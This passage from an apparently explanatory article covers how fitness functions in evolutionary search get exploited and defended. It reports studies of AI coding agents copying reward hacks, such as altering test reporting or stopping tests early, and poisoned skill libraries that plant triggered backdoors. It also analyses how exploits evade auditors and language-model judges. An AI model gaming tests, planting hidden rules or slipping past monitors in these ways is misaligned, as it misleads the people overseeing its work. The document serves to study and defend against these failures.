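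Random search is a stronger rival to genetic algorithms. *Sparse-RS* (2020) presents an attack that makes random changes to a few pixels and keeps those that improve the score, which amounts to evolution with a population of one and no crossover. According to the paper, the version that accepts any wrong label changed fewer pixels than every other attack in the comparison, including those with full access to the network. If that result holds up, an attacker who uses a larger population is mostly wasting queries.

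*Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation* (Williams, 2023) reports the opposite. At small query budgets, its population-based attack, which uses steps that resemble crossover and mutation, succeeded more often than Sparse-RS and changed fewer pixels. Each paper reports better results for its own method, so neither result settles the matter.

Su and colleagues compared differential evolution with random search in their one-pixel experiments, but how much evolution contributed is unclear because they describe the random search's budget in two ways. One passage gives it 100 random changes per image, and another gives it the same 80,000 evaluations as evolution. If it made only 100 changes, those were enough for half of the altered images on one network, and evolution used well over 100 times as many queries to gain another 19 percentage points. If the budgets were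 equal, that gain is a fair measure of what evolution contributed, and the 48-point gap on VGG16 is strong evidence in its favour.

Other methods probably work better than genetic algorithms when the attacker can make very few queries. *Hard-Label Based Small Query Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Park, 2024) uses a separate pretrained network to guide a label-only attack. Its success rate was about five times that of the methods it was compared with, especially at budgets of 100 and 250 queries. A genetic algorithm with a population of six would get through only about 17 to 42 generations on those budgets.

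In their October 2026 survey, Dong and colleagues conclude that an evolutionary attack's success also depends on how it represents candidates, how it scores them, what feedback it gets from the victim and how many queries it can make. Studies often vary several of these at once, so it is hard to isolate what evolution itself contributes. They are otherwise enthusiastic about the method, but they call for more controlled comparisons with other black-box searches.

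A researcher could make this comparison without much difficulty by running four searches on the same images, using GenAttack's coarse grid and fitness score and a fixed number of queries: the full genetic algorithm, the same algorithm without crossover, a single candidate that keeps only improvements, and a gradient estimator. Any difference between the first two would be due to crossover, and the third would show whether a population of six uses the queries better than a single candidate.

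## What if an attacker supplies candidates or scores?

The attackers in the previous section ran their own evolution against somebody else's model. An attacker who tampers with somebody else's run instead has four ways in:

| What the attacker supplies | What the attacker needs | How selection amplifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate | A shared archive, memory or code base that accepts outside work | Descendants inherit its features for as long as they score well |
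| A false score | Control of a computer that evaluates candidates | A poor candidate gets extra offspring, and elitism may keep it |
| Evaluation data | A way to add or change test cases | Every candidate takes the same test, so any that fit the changed cases gain |
| Something that sways the judge | Text that the judge reads, or control of the judge | Features that win the judge over accumulate |

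Real volunteer computing projects have had to deal with false results. The evidence on the other three comes from laboratory experiments in which researchers set up both the system and the cheating.

### Evolution on other people's computers

Slow evaluations are easy to share out because each candidate can be evaluated on a separate computer. Volunteer computing projects send such work to people's home machines in return for points and a place in a public ranking, and even these rewards attract cheats. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life, sent every task to two participants and compared their answers. *Pipelined Algorithms to Detect Cheating in Long-Term Grid Computations* (2009) quotes the project's director as saying that about 1 per cent of users cheated, and that dealing with them took half of the project's resources.

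Unlike SETI@home, MilkyWay@home runs an evolutionary algorithm. *Evolving N-Body Simulations to Determine the Origin and Structure* (Desell, Magdon-Ismail and colleagues, 2011) describes how it evolves four numbers that specify a dwarf galaxy, until the galaxy's simulated remains match a real stream of stars around the Milky Way. One search takes at least 30,000 simulations. The larger simulations average 15 hours each, so a search using them would take a single processor about 51 years, and sending each one out twice would take a lot of extra computing time.

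The project's earlier system left many results unchecked because they could not improve the population. That protected the search, but a volunteer could send in made-up poor scores and still have a decent chance of collecting the points. The 2011 system also checks some of the poor results, with a probability that depends on the computer's record. The probability starts at 10 per cent, rises by 10 percentage points whenever a result proves wrong, and falls by a twentieth of its value after each confirmed result, though never below 10 per cent. Under these rules, a computer that always sends in made-up poor scores will have every result checked after about 28 results on average, but will have earned points for about 19 of them. An honest computer that makes one mistake needs about 100 correct results to get back to 10 per cent.

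The project always sends a result that would improve the population to other computers for confirmation. In its "optimistic" mode, the search may breed from the result before it is confirmed. A candidate with a false score can therefore produce offspring before the check removes it, but those offspring must still be scored themselves.

### How much cheating can evolution withstand?

Evolutionary algorithms have some resistance to cheating even without checks. Muszynski, Varrette and Bouvry (2012), in *Convergence Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in the Presence of Crash-Faults and Cheaters*, modeled a cheat as someone who alters the output of some or all tasks, and gave the first formal proof that an evolutionary algorithm can still converge despite such cheating. Such a proof establishes that the search eventually converges, but not how long it takes. Muszynski (2015), in *Cheating-Tolerance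 of Parallel and Distributed Evolutionary Algorithms in Desktop Grids*, also proved that the search does not converge in some cases, and concluded that the selection mechanism is crucial.

In the same thesis, Muszynski studied a peer-to-peer version, where computers exchange candidates directly with their neighbours. Its weak point was the network, where an attack that split up the connections defeated the protocol with very few cheats. One possible remedy is a consensus protocol, which lets computers agree on a result even if some of them send false information. Kucharavy, Monti and colleagues (2023) proved that one class of evolutionary search works with two such protocols.

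The share of false scores that a genetic algorithm can withstand depends on the problem. Cotta (2023), in *On the Performance of Evolutionary Algorithms with Unreliable Fitness Information*, ran an elitist genetic algorithm with 100 candidates and falsified between 0 and 50 per cent of its evaluations. Each false score reversed the candidate's position within the range of scores seen so far. If that range was 30 to 70, a candidate with a true score of 35 got 65.

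On OneMax with 100 bits, cheating barely affected the quality of the best string found, except at extreme rates, but the search needed up to nearly ten times as many evaluations to get equally close to the optimum. On LeadingOnes, which counts only the ones before the first zero, the algorithm no longer reached the optimum reliably even at the lowest rate of cheating, 5 per cent. Losing one bit in OneMax lowers the score by one point, whereas a LeadingOnes string that starts with 80 ones and loses the third drops to a score of 2. That may be why mixing good candidates with impostors does much more damage on LeadingOnes.

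Random noise is easier to withstand than an attacker who can supply any score. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) proves that two simple evolutionary algorithms solve OneMax in roughly the same time with noise as without it, even if the noise affects a constant share of evaluations, provided that each parent has enough offspring. The noise in that proof flips a few bits before the evaluator counts them, so a wrong score is usually close to the right one.

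### One false score among 1,000

Suppose a run has 1,000 candidates, uses tournaments of two and always keeps its best candidate. An attacker reports the top score for one poor candidate. Every other score is correct, including those of that candidate's offspring.

The impostor wins every tournament it enters, so it fills about two of the 1,000 parent places in each generation. Its offspring inherit its poor design but not its false score, so they score low and mostly die out, and the takeover formula does not apply. The impostor itself stays until a correctly scored candidate outscores it, which may never happen. It occupies the place that elitism reserves for the best candidate, so the real best has about a 14 per cent chance of leaving no offspring in a given generation. When the run ends, the owner receives the impostor as the winner.

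Other selection schemes can make this much worse. Under roulette-wheel selection, a larger false score gets more parent places. If 1,000 honest candidates average 50 and the attacker reports 50,000 for one candidate, that candidate fills about half of the parent places in every generation.

The number of false scores matters too, and its effect depends on how parents are selected. An attacker with 1 per cent of the computers can give about ten candidates a false top score in each generation. These candidates fill about 2 per cent of the parent places when parents are chosen in tournaments of two, and about 7 per cent in tournaments of seven. They fill every place in an evolution strategy that breeds only from the best ten.

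Now suppose that a second computer rescores every prospective parent, including the candidate that elitism would keep, and the owner rejects any whose two scores disagree. The single impostor fails at once. About 570 of the 1,000 candidates win at least one tournament of two, so this adds 57 per cent to the cost of evaluation. With tournaments of seven, only about 330 candidates win, and the extra cost is 33 per cent. (This assumes that two honest computers give the same score, which is why MilkyWay@home had to adapt its code to give the same results on different kinds of machine.)

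If the attacker controls 1 per cent of the computers, about one recheck in 100 also lands on one of them, and the impostors' share of parent places under tournaments of two falls from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. A larger group of colluding cheats would confirm each other's lies more often. *Algorithmic Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing under Collusion* (2013) notes that sending out duplicate tasks cannot guarantee correct answers when workers collude. It also shows that verifying answers with a very small probability can keep selfish workers honest, even if they collude. But an attacker who wants to ruin the run, rather than earn rewards, may not care about losing points.

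Rescoring parents also misses most false low scores, because a candidate with a low score is seldom chosen as a parent. An attacker with 1 per cent of the computers can therefore hide about 1 per cent of all improvements by giving them low scores. Spot checks on a tenth of the poor results would recover only a tenth of those improvements.

### Cheats that pass from agent to agent

Rechecking scores won't expose a candidate that exploits the fitness function, because any computer that runs the function correctly will give it the same high score. An attacker who can submit such a candidate to a shared archive therefore doesn't need to falsify any scores. If the other contributors are AI agents that read the archive before writing their own code, the exploit can spread without breeding in the usual sense.

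Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested how readily this happens. Their experiments had no attacker, so they produced the cheating agents themselves by training small models on documents about the test environment and then rewarding them for passing programming tests with a known weakness. One source agent mostly learned to change how the test program reports its results, and the other mostly learned to stop the tests early.

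Fourteen other models then solved programming tasks after seeing three, five or ten programs by a source agent, all written for other tasks and all with a passing result. Hu and colleagues counted a cheat only if the code contained a known trick, passed the weak test and failed a stricter one. The table gives the percentage of programs that cheated:

| Model that saw the examples | Reporting cheat, 3 examples | Reporting cheat, 10 examples | Early-stop cheat, 10 examples |
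|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.8 | 76.7 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2 | 40.9 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Of the seven models not in the table, one copied the reporting cheat in 11 to 16 per cent of its programs, and the other six hardly ever cheated. A low rate can mean that a model is unwilling to cheat or too weak to understand the trick. The reporting cheat probably spread better because it looks like ordinary test equipment that a programmer might reuse.

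Low cheating rates on the first attempt can also mislead. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a cheat on its first attempt. But after seeing ten programs with the reporting cheat, it went on to cheat in about a quarter of the tasks where its first attempt had failed and it had received the error messages.

Hu and colleagues then took the source agent away and let each model pass its successful programs on to a fresh copy of itself. Suppose a small share $x$ of the passing programs are cheats and the next agent sees $k$ of them. The chance that one of the $k$ is a cheat is about $kx$. If the agent then cheats with probability $\theta$, and otherwise writes a passing program with probability $u$, the share of cheats in the next round is about

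$$x' = \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x.$$

Cheating spreads when $k\theta/u$ is above 1. With five examples and $\theta = 0.1$, an agent that passes 90 per cent of its tasks without cheating cuts the share of cheats by almost half each round, because its honest programs dilute them, while an agent that passes only 25 per cent doubles the share.

The experiments fit this pattern. On the full set of tasks, honest programs generally reduced the share of cheating ones. On tasks that a model solved honestly at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains, and with Gemini 3.1 Pro the early-stop cheat became more common as the chain went on.

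Along the Gemini chains, the code also gained more comments justifying the cheat, and the comments became more persuasive. Programs from later in the chain led other models to cheat more often, in a test where each model saw ten programs and could revise its failed attempts. Qwen3-235B cheated in 16 per cent of the tasks it had first failed after seeing programs from the original source, compared with 79 per cent after seeing programs from the sixth step. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from zero to 38 per cent. The chain may have selected for persuasive comments, although nobody scored them, because a comment that persuades the next agent to copy the cheat gets copied with it.

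Cheats also spread through a shared memory of past solutions and through plans written in plain language. When the first source agent wrote the plans and could revise them after failed tests, Llama 3.3 70B cheated on 41 per cent of the problems, compared with none under an honest planner. Models that assigned tasks to other agents often chose the cheating agent more frequently than an honest version of it, partly because of its record.

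These results depend on conditions the researchers created. The tests had a known weakness, and source agents that had gone through only one of the two training steps passed on almost nothing. When a model combined the work of four agents into one program, the result almost never contained a cheat if at least one honest agent had also passed the test.

### A judge that has seen the result

Some systems use a language model as a judge to accept or reject each candidate. An attacker can influence the judge through anything it reads, including the candidate's comments and the results of earlier tests. When Hu and colleagues showed their judges that a program had passed the weak test, most judges accepted more cheats than when they saw only the code. A cheat that passes the test can therefore make the judge less likely to reject it.

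Repeated attempts add to the problem. If a judge wrongly accepts 5 per cent of cheats and its mistakes are independent, an evolutionary run that submits 20 cheating variants has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. With 100 variants, success is nearly certain. Offspring of the accepted variant then inherit whatever wording or structure got it accepted.

### Poisoned tasks

Test data is an attractive target because one change affects every candidate. Suppose an attacker adds five tasks with wrong reference answers to a 95-task benchmark. A feature that produces those five answers without lowering performance on the other tasks then raises a candidate's score by five points.

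Self-evolving agents may take such tasks from the public. Many keep a library of skills, which are written instructions they distil from past tasks and reuse on later ones. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who can add a limited number of tasks with reference answers but cannot edit the skills or see the agent's records. The attacker tries to make the agent write a harmful rule into its skills. The rule takes effect only when a later task contains a trigger the attacker chose, so the agent otherwise works normally. For example, an auditing agent might leave suspicious transactions out of its report whenever the trigger appears.

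The researchers distinguish attacks that make the agent add something to a correct answer, such as a malicious link, from attacks that make it answer wrongly. They consider wrong answers harder to achieve, because self-evolution reinforces whatever solves the task. When they tested a simple version of the attack on one language model, aiming only to add something to correct answers, it worked on 28.8 per cent of the triggered tasks on average and failed completely in three of eight settings. They report that their full method did substantially better without harming ordinary performance.

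The attacker in these experiments knows how the agent evolves, has the owner's legitimate tasks and can practise on a substitute agent. Lin, Wu and colleagues consider this realistic because much of the software is open source and the tasks often come from public collections. A company that keeps its tasks private would be harder to attack. The agents revise a single library of skills instead of breeding a population, so the experiments show that a poisoned lesson can persist, but not that it would outcompete many other candidates.

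A harmful rule may be hard to stop once it gets into the agent's own updates. Lin and colleagues found that the Hermes agent's security scanner blocked only one of the 40 planted attacks mentioned earlier, and even that one counts among the 40 that persisted. They attribute this to the scanner's poor coverage of changes the agent makes to itself.

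## How can a fitness function be made harder to exploit?

A scanner that blocks one in 40 planted attacks offers little protection by itself, but a designer can combine several defenses. Some limit what a candidate can be, some change how the evaluator computes the score, and some apply after scoring, when the algorithm picks parents and the designer picks a winner. Google's advice to customers who run AlphaEvolve on its cloud service covers many of these defenses and is reasonably representative of current practice.

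### Limiting what can change

In LLM-driven evolutionary search, the model can either rewrite a whole file or edit only the blocks that the designer marked. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with marked blocks. If Prism's memory limit had been outside those blocks, no edit could have deleted it. Small edits also keep each program close to its parent. Cheng and colleagues compare this to the penalties in reinforcement learning that stop a model from changing too much at once.

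Cheng and colleagues don't report how often exploits appeared under each rule, so the size of the benefit is unknown. A narrow block also rules out many changes to a program's overall design, which were among the edits most likely to raise its score in EvoTrace. They therefore suggest switching to whole-file rewrites when a search needs more variety, after removing any code that doesn't need to evolve.

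Marking a block of code as editable doesn't by itself protect the code outside it. In the KV cache experiment, the exploit came back in a function that the researchers had marked as off limits, because the software ignored the marks. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, an undated documentation page, advises checking that the code outside the block is unchanged. Even perfect enforcement can't stop an exploit inside the block, such as a list that reports a false length.

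### Keeping the scorer out of reach

A candidate that can read or change the scoring code can exploit it directly, as Yu and colleagues' agent did when the researchers removed the protections around its grader. Google Cloud recommends putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model can't see. It also recommends rejecting any program that contains certain Python features, such as `os`, `eval` and `getattr`, which could let it reach outside its task.

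A list of forbidden features is weak protection because it has to be complete. The published list omits Python's built-in `open`, which a program could use to overwrite a file of correct answers, and it allows a class with a false length. A stronger design runs the candidate in a separate process with no access to the evaluator's files and accepts only plain text as output. If the candidate has to print its list as numbers and the evaluator counts them, a false length has no effect.

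Hiding the scoring code also hides information that helps the search find legitimate solutions. Cheng and colleagues varied how much feedback the model received from the evaluator on a cloud-scheduling problem. The resulting programs cut costs by 7.7 per cent when the evaluator reported only the total cost, by 10.2 per cent when it gave a full breakdown of every test, and by 13.0 per cent when it gave details of the five worst cases. The researchers attribute the smaller cut with the full breakdown to overfitting, so a designer may lose little by withholding some details.

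Isolating the evaluator protects it from tampering by the programs it scores, but doesn't correct flaws in the fitness function. If the evaluator never counts transactions, a program can leave out 297 of 300 without penalty, even if it has no access to the evaluator.

### Changing the conditions

An exploit often depends on some detail that stays the same in every test, like the alternating food and poison in Ellefsen's experiment. Changing that detail at random between tests removes the exploit's advantage. Nick Jakobi applied a version of this idea to evolved robots in the 1990s and called it the radical envelope of noise. A simulator gets some things roughly right and others wrong, so the designer adds noise to the unreliable parts until a controller can succeed only by using the reliable ones.

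*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) used a simulator based on measurements of real robots in water. The simulator left out fluid dynamics because modelling them would have taken too much computation. To make up for this, the researchers varied properties such as the robots' top speed from trial to trial, added errors to the sensor readings at every step and simulated water currents. They then tested the top three controllers for each task on the real robots.

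Noise helps only with the details that someone thinks to vary, and evolved behavior can depend on a simulator in subtle ways. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics* (2026), two simulated robots evolved signals for finding food in a flat, two-dimensional world. The signals worked only partly when the researchers moved the robots into a three-dimensional simulator with friction and inertia. The researchers suggest that the signals never carried all the useful information, because some of it lay in how the robots moved in the first simulator.

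Random tests can also miss a rare fault. Suppose the earlier checker for negative values of a function draws 100 new points at random for each test, instead of using fixed ones. A function that is negative over half of the interval now has practically no chance of passing. But one that is negative only over a thousandth of the interval passes with probability

$$0.999^{100} \approx 0.90,$$

and if that dip is deep enough, it lowers the average as much as a wide one. Elitism would then preserve the lucky pass. If the evaluator retests the stored winner on new points in every generation, the winner has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 50 generations.

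Randomness also makes it harder to recognise real improvements. Cheng and colleagues studied a network simulation in which data flows started at slightly random times. They found that GEPA, a search system that first tries each new program on a small sample of tests, rejected 89 to 97 per cent of proposals in this simulation. They recommend using the median of several evaluations, which takes more computing time.

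Google Cloud seems to advise the opposite, which is to fix the random seeds so that the same program always gets the same score. This prevents a candidate from winning by luck, but it gives candidates a fixed set of conditions to exploit, as Ofria's organisms did. Google's page therefore also recommends checking the winners on held-out data. Another option is to use the same conditions for every candidate in a generation and change them for the next, so that comparisons within a generation are fair but no set of conditions lasts long enough for candidates to adapt to it.

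### Checking validity before performance

A program that skips the work will often look fast or efficient, so the evaluator should check that it did the work before measuring its performance. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* divides evaluation into three stages: whether the code runs and is safe to run, whether its output is correct and obeys the constraints, and how well it performs. After their load-balancing exploit, Cheng and colleagues added a check of the second kind, which requires at least one copy of every expert.

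Rejecting a failed program outright can discard a good idea. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, a program timed out after 600 seconds, and a repaired version that took 2.6 seconds became the best program of the run. Google Cloud recommends partial credit for similar reasons, so a program that passes four of five tests scores 0.8.

Partial credit creates a price for breaking a rule. Suppose the evaluator computes

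$$\text{fitness} = \text{score} - w \times \text{violation}.$$

If the penalty for a violation of size $p$ is $wp$, a candidate still gains whenever the violation raises its score by more than $wp$. Google Cloud lists this as a known risk and suggests raising the weight $w$ substantially. That works if the score has an upper limit and the smallest violation isn't too small. If a bug lets a candidate get a score of ten billion, a penalty of 100,000 is too small to matter.

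A safer rule ranks any valid candidate above any invalid one, whatever their scores, and ranks invalid candidates by how small their violations are. A high score then can't make up for a violation, but selection can still favor partial progress toward validity. The rule needs rank or tournament selection, because roulette-wheel selection requires a single number for each candidate. It also enforces only the rules that the evaluator checks.

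### Exact checks and proofs

For some problems, a short check covers everything the designer wants. A sorting program is correct if its output is in order and contains the same items as its input, the same number of times. The evaluator can check both conditions exactly for any one input, and a proof can establish them for all inputs. The proof must cover both conditions, because GenProg's program that returned an empty list would satisfy the first one for every input.

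The checking code must also be correct. Suppose a circle-packing checker rejects a pair of circles if the distance between their centres is less than the sum of their radii. Computers use the special value NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity, and every "less than" comparison with NaN is false. A circle centred at NaN therefore passes the checks for overlap and for crossing the edge of the square, even if its radius is ten billion. The checker should instead accept a pair only if the distance is at least the sum of the radii. That comparison is also false for NaN, so the checker would reject the pair.

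Known limits on the answer give another cheap check. If 26 circles fit in a square with sides of length 1 without overlapping, their total area is at most 1. It follows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{26} r_i \le \sqrt{\frac{26}{\pi}} \approx 2.88,$$

so an evaluator that adds up the radii can reject any score above 2.88 without knowing what went wrong. It would still miss a set of circles that overlap very slightly and score 2.64.

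### Held-out tests and language-model judges

A held-out test plays no part in selection, so candidates can't evolve to fit it. It catches programs that have learned the answers to the tests used in the search, such as the scaffolds with hard-coded crash types. But it doesn't catch an exploit of the evaluator if the same evaluator scores the held-out cases. The scheduler that leaves out most of the transactions would do the same on new workloads and again get an excellent score.

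Held-out tests also become less reliable when designers use them to choose between results. If a designer runs a search 20 times and keeps the result with the best held-out score, the designer has used the test for selection and needs a new one to evaluate that result.

A language model can also look for cheating by reading the code. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared this method with held-out tests on 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each coding agent worked in a folder that contained most of the test cases and the script that ran them, so cheating was easy. The researchers held out 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to ten, and people reviewed the submissions that the detection methods flagged.

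A GPT-5 judge performed very well on problems with sound tests. It reviewed 308 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, most of them to such problems. On the problems with sound tests, it missed no known cheat and wrongly flagged one honest solution. Gabor and colleagues concluded that hidden tests added little. Fourteen submissions, including some from Google's Gemini CLI, passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of these were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's shortcuts passed all visible and hidden tests without solving the problem in general.

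These results rest on very few cheats. The researchers confirmed 12 among the 308 submissions, and their published rates imply that only about four came from problems with sound tests. A judge that misses 40 per cent of cheats would still have a 13 per cent chance of catching all four. GPT-5 missed two of the 12, both on a problem with an incorrect test case.

The comparison also slightly understates the value of held-out tests for evolution. Two of Claude Code's three hard-coded submissions on the sound problems failed even the visible tests, so a held-out test had nothing more to catch. In an evolutionary run, such low scorers would seldom become parents anyway. The dangerous cheats are those that score well. Both hard-coded submissions that passed all the visible tests on sound problems, one from each agent, failed hidden tests.

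The experiment can't show how well the judge would work under selection, because the agents got no feedback from it and left no offspring. Contest solutions are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that judges were much less reliable on changes to large software projects in another benchmark, ImpossibleBench. The experiment still supports using a judge as an additional check. A judge that reads the code without knowing whether it passed is preferable, because Hu and colleagues' judges accepted more cheats when they knew the test result.

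People can also inspect the winning programs, but these are often too long to read, and some of AlphaEvolve's have more than 1,000 lines. The mathematicians in Bäuerle and colleagues' study mostly looked instead at the objects the programs built, such as a set of points, and at pictures of them. Before committing to a run of several days, they often ran a short experiment, found a loophole, changed the evaluator and started again. One mathematician said it took "a lot of effort to close the loopholes".

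### An audit of every candidate

If an exploit spreads through the population early, checking only the final winner can waste the whole run. Vesper, a search system in which coding agents write the new programs, has a second agent inspect each program after scoring. Any program the second agent judges to be exploiting the evaluator can't become a parent.

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, tested Vesper on packing 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. They ran each version twice, with the same token budget. In some versions, the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts:

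| Model writing the programs | Database | Flagged by the audit | Best valid score with audit | Best valid score without audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without the audit, the stronger model's runs reported scores above ten billion, and the researchers discarded everything above 3 to find the best valid score. With the audit, no score above 3 passed, even though the auditor was the smaller of the two models. This is good evidence that an audit can remove blatant exploits, but a one-line check against the limit of 2.88 would have removed the impossible scores with much less computation.

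The audit did not improve the packings. With auditing, the best valid score was the same in one comparison and lower in the other three, although the paper's text reports a gain for the stronger model. Auditing also used tokens, and the stronger model's audited runs produced about a quarter fewer candidates. Each version had only two runs, so luck could explain the small differences in score.

The audit had little chance to help on this task. In one setting, the stronger model matched the best human result after using about a tenth of its budget, perhaps before exploits could crowd out parents that didn't exploit the fitness function. A harder problem, on which progress takes the whole run, would be a better test. Ishibashi and colleagues also don't report a human check of the flagged programs, so the rates in the table may include false alarms, and nobody knows how many subtle exploits the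 auditor missed.

Ishibashi and colleagues' finding that the more capable model cheated more is based on only two models and one task. By contrast, Oved and colleagues' audit found no exploits among the winners of 120 circle-packing runs. The difference may be due to Vesper's agents being able to read and write files in a workspace that initially contained the evaluation code, but Ishibashi and colleagues don't describe how the exploits worked.

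### When selection acts on the detector

An audit that stops candidates from reproducing is part of selection, even if its result isn't added to the fitness score. It favours candidates that don't exploit the fitness function, but among those that do, it favours the ones whose exploits it misses.

Suppose an exploit has the top score and the algorithm uses tournaments of size $s$. While the exploit is rare, each carrier wins about $s$ parent places per generation. If a share $m$ of its offspring get past the auditor, the exploit spreads when

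$$s\,m > 1.$$

With tournaments of two and an auditor that misses 5 per cent of cheats by chance, $sm$ is 0.1 and the exploit dies out. But if the auditor misses a cheat because of something heritable, such as a convincing comment or an unusual way of writing the code, it will also miss nearly all of that cheat's offspring. Then $sm$ is close to 2 and the exploit spreads almost as fast as it would without an audit. Five such cheats among 905 surviving candidates would grow to about three-quarters of the population after eight generations.

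At that point the auditor flags almost nothing, just as it would if cheating had stopped. To tell which has happened, the designer needs a second detector that has no influence on selection. If it finds cheats that the auditor missed, the safest response is to repair the fitness function and restart from a population that predates the exploit. Adding the second detector to the audit would leave the designer without an independent check.

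Cheng and colleagues saw a detector fail more directly. They evolved teams of AI agents that write software, using a score that fell as an automatic annotator found more failures, including failures to verify the work. When the search could change which agents a team contained, it removed the one that verified the work, which Cheng and colleagues call reward hacking. The resulting team succeeded on 30 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the original team and 53 per cent for an earlier evolved team. Counting a missing verification step as a failed one would have removed the incentive to drop the verifying agent, and an edit limit protecting that agent would have prevented its removal.

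Google Cloud nevertheless recommends putting verification results into the fitness score as penalties. This is sensible for exact checks, because a program can only satisfy them by meeting the condition. It is riskier for indirect signs of cheating. For example, Google Cloud suggests checking evaluation time, since a program that finishes in microseconds has probably hard-coded the answer. If that check affects selection, a program can pass it by waiting a second before returning the hard-coded answer. The check may stay useful for much longer if it only alerts a person, who then reads the code.

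### Several objectives, diversity and novelty

If a fitness function adds three scores together, a candidate can win by scoring extremely high on one and poorly on the others. Google Cloud warns of this and suggests lowering the weight of the score being exploited, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

Multi-objective selection keeps the scores separate, and one candidate beats another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A fast program that gives wrong answers therefore can't displace a slower, correct one, so exploiting one objective isn't enough to take over the population. But the fast program stays in the population indefinitely if nothing else is as fast, and the designer still has to choose a winner from the candidates that remain.

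One objective can be a prediction of how well a candidate will perform in reality. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) introduces this "transferability approach" for robots. A related method in *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) uses a few trials on a physical robot and a statistical model to estimate which simulated behaviours will transfer. But selection can also exploit the model's errors, so the designer needs to keep running real tests on the candidates the model rates most highly.

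Quality-diversity search can confine an exploit to part of the archive. If a MAP-Elites archive has 1,000 cells and an exploit works in just one, the exploit supplies about one parent in 1,000 when the algorithm picks cells at random. This protects the other lines of descent much better than tournament selection does. The protection fails if variants of the exploit can fill many cells, and a designer who chooses the highest-scoring solution in the archive will still choose the exploit.

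The available evidence doesn't suggest that diversity prevents exploits. AlphaEvolve's exploits and Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images both evolved under MAP-Elites. The walking-robot study shows that evolution can produce many different ways to move, but it doesn't test whether diversity makes exploits rarer.

Novelty search drops the designer's score during the run and rewards candidates for behaving differently from those seen before. A typical measure is the average distance to the $k$ most similar earlier behaviours,

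$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(x, x_i),$$

where $d$ might be the distance between the places where two robots end up. There is no longer a reward for a high score as such, so flaws in the original score stop guiding the search. But $\rho$ is also a fitness function. The Tsukuba robot that flew away would have scored extremely well on it, because no walking robot ends up anywhere near a flying one. Novelty search may therefore be better at finding bugs in a simulator than at avoiding them.

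### Choosing at random among the top candidates

In the earlier example with one exploit per 10,000 candidates, the top scorer among 100,000 is almost surely an exploit with a value of −5. The designer could instead pick at random from the top 1 per cent, which contains about 1,000 candidates. About ten of these are exploits, so the chance of picking one is about 1 per cent, and the expected value of the pick is about 1.8.

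Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed choosing this way under the name "quantilizer", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. The method starts from a base distribution, meaning some trusted way of producing candidates, and draws at random from the top share $q$ by score. No candidate then becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If $c$ is a cost that is never negative,

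$$\text{expected cost of the choice} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected cost under the base distribution}.$$

For the top 10 per cent, the cost is at most ten times what it would be for an ordinary random draw, however badly the designer wrote the score. The choice of $q$ matters a great deal in the example:

| Share to choose from | Chance of picking an exploit | Expected $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.1% | 1.2 |
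| Top 1% | 1% | 1.8 |
| Top 0.3% | 3% | 1.9 |
| Top 0.1% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Top 0.02% | 50% | −1.1 |
| Top 0.01% | nearly 100% | −5.0 |

A smaller share improves the result at first and then suddenly ruins it. *Embedded Agency* objects that the method leaves open how to set the acceptable risk and estimate the expected error, and that increasing the optimization pressure seems to help until it fails. In the example, the designer would need to know how common exploits are, which is usually unknown. The guarantee is also relative. If an exploit did a million units of harm instead of 5, a 1 per cent chance of picking one would be far too high.

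*Embedded Agency* also asks where a trusted base distribution comes from, a question that is harder to answer for a genetic algorithm. The distribution might consist of ordinary designs by human engineers, or of programs that a language model writes from the task description alone. A population that has already evolved on the flawed score is unsuitable, because if an exploit has taken over, drawing at random from the top 1 per cent offers no protection.

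An agent that chooses in this way has no special reason to keep doing so when it improves its own code or builds another agent, so the designer would have to protect the rule from editing.

Random choice works better when combined with inspection. Suppose the designer can measure the true value of only ten of the 100,000 candidates. If these are the ten with the highest scores, about nine will be exploits on average, and more than half the time all ten will be. If the designer instead draws ten at random from the top 1 per cent and keeps the one with the highest measured value, its expected value is about 3.0, nearly as high as the 3.1 of the top-scoring ordinary candidate in the whole sample. The designer doesn't need to know in advance what the exploit looks like.

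## Does it help to let the tests evolve too?

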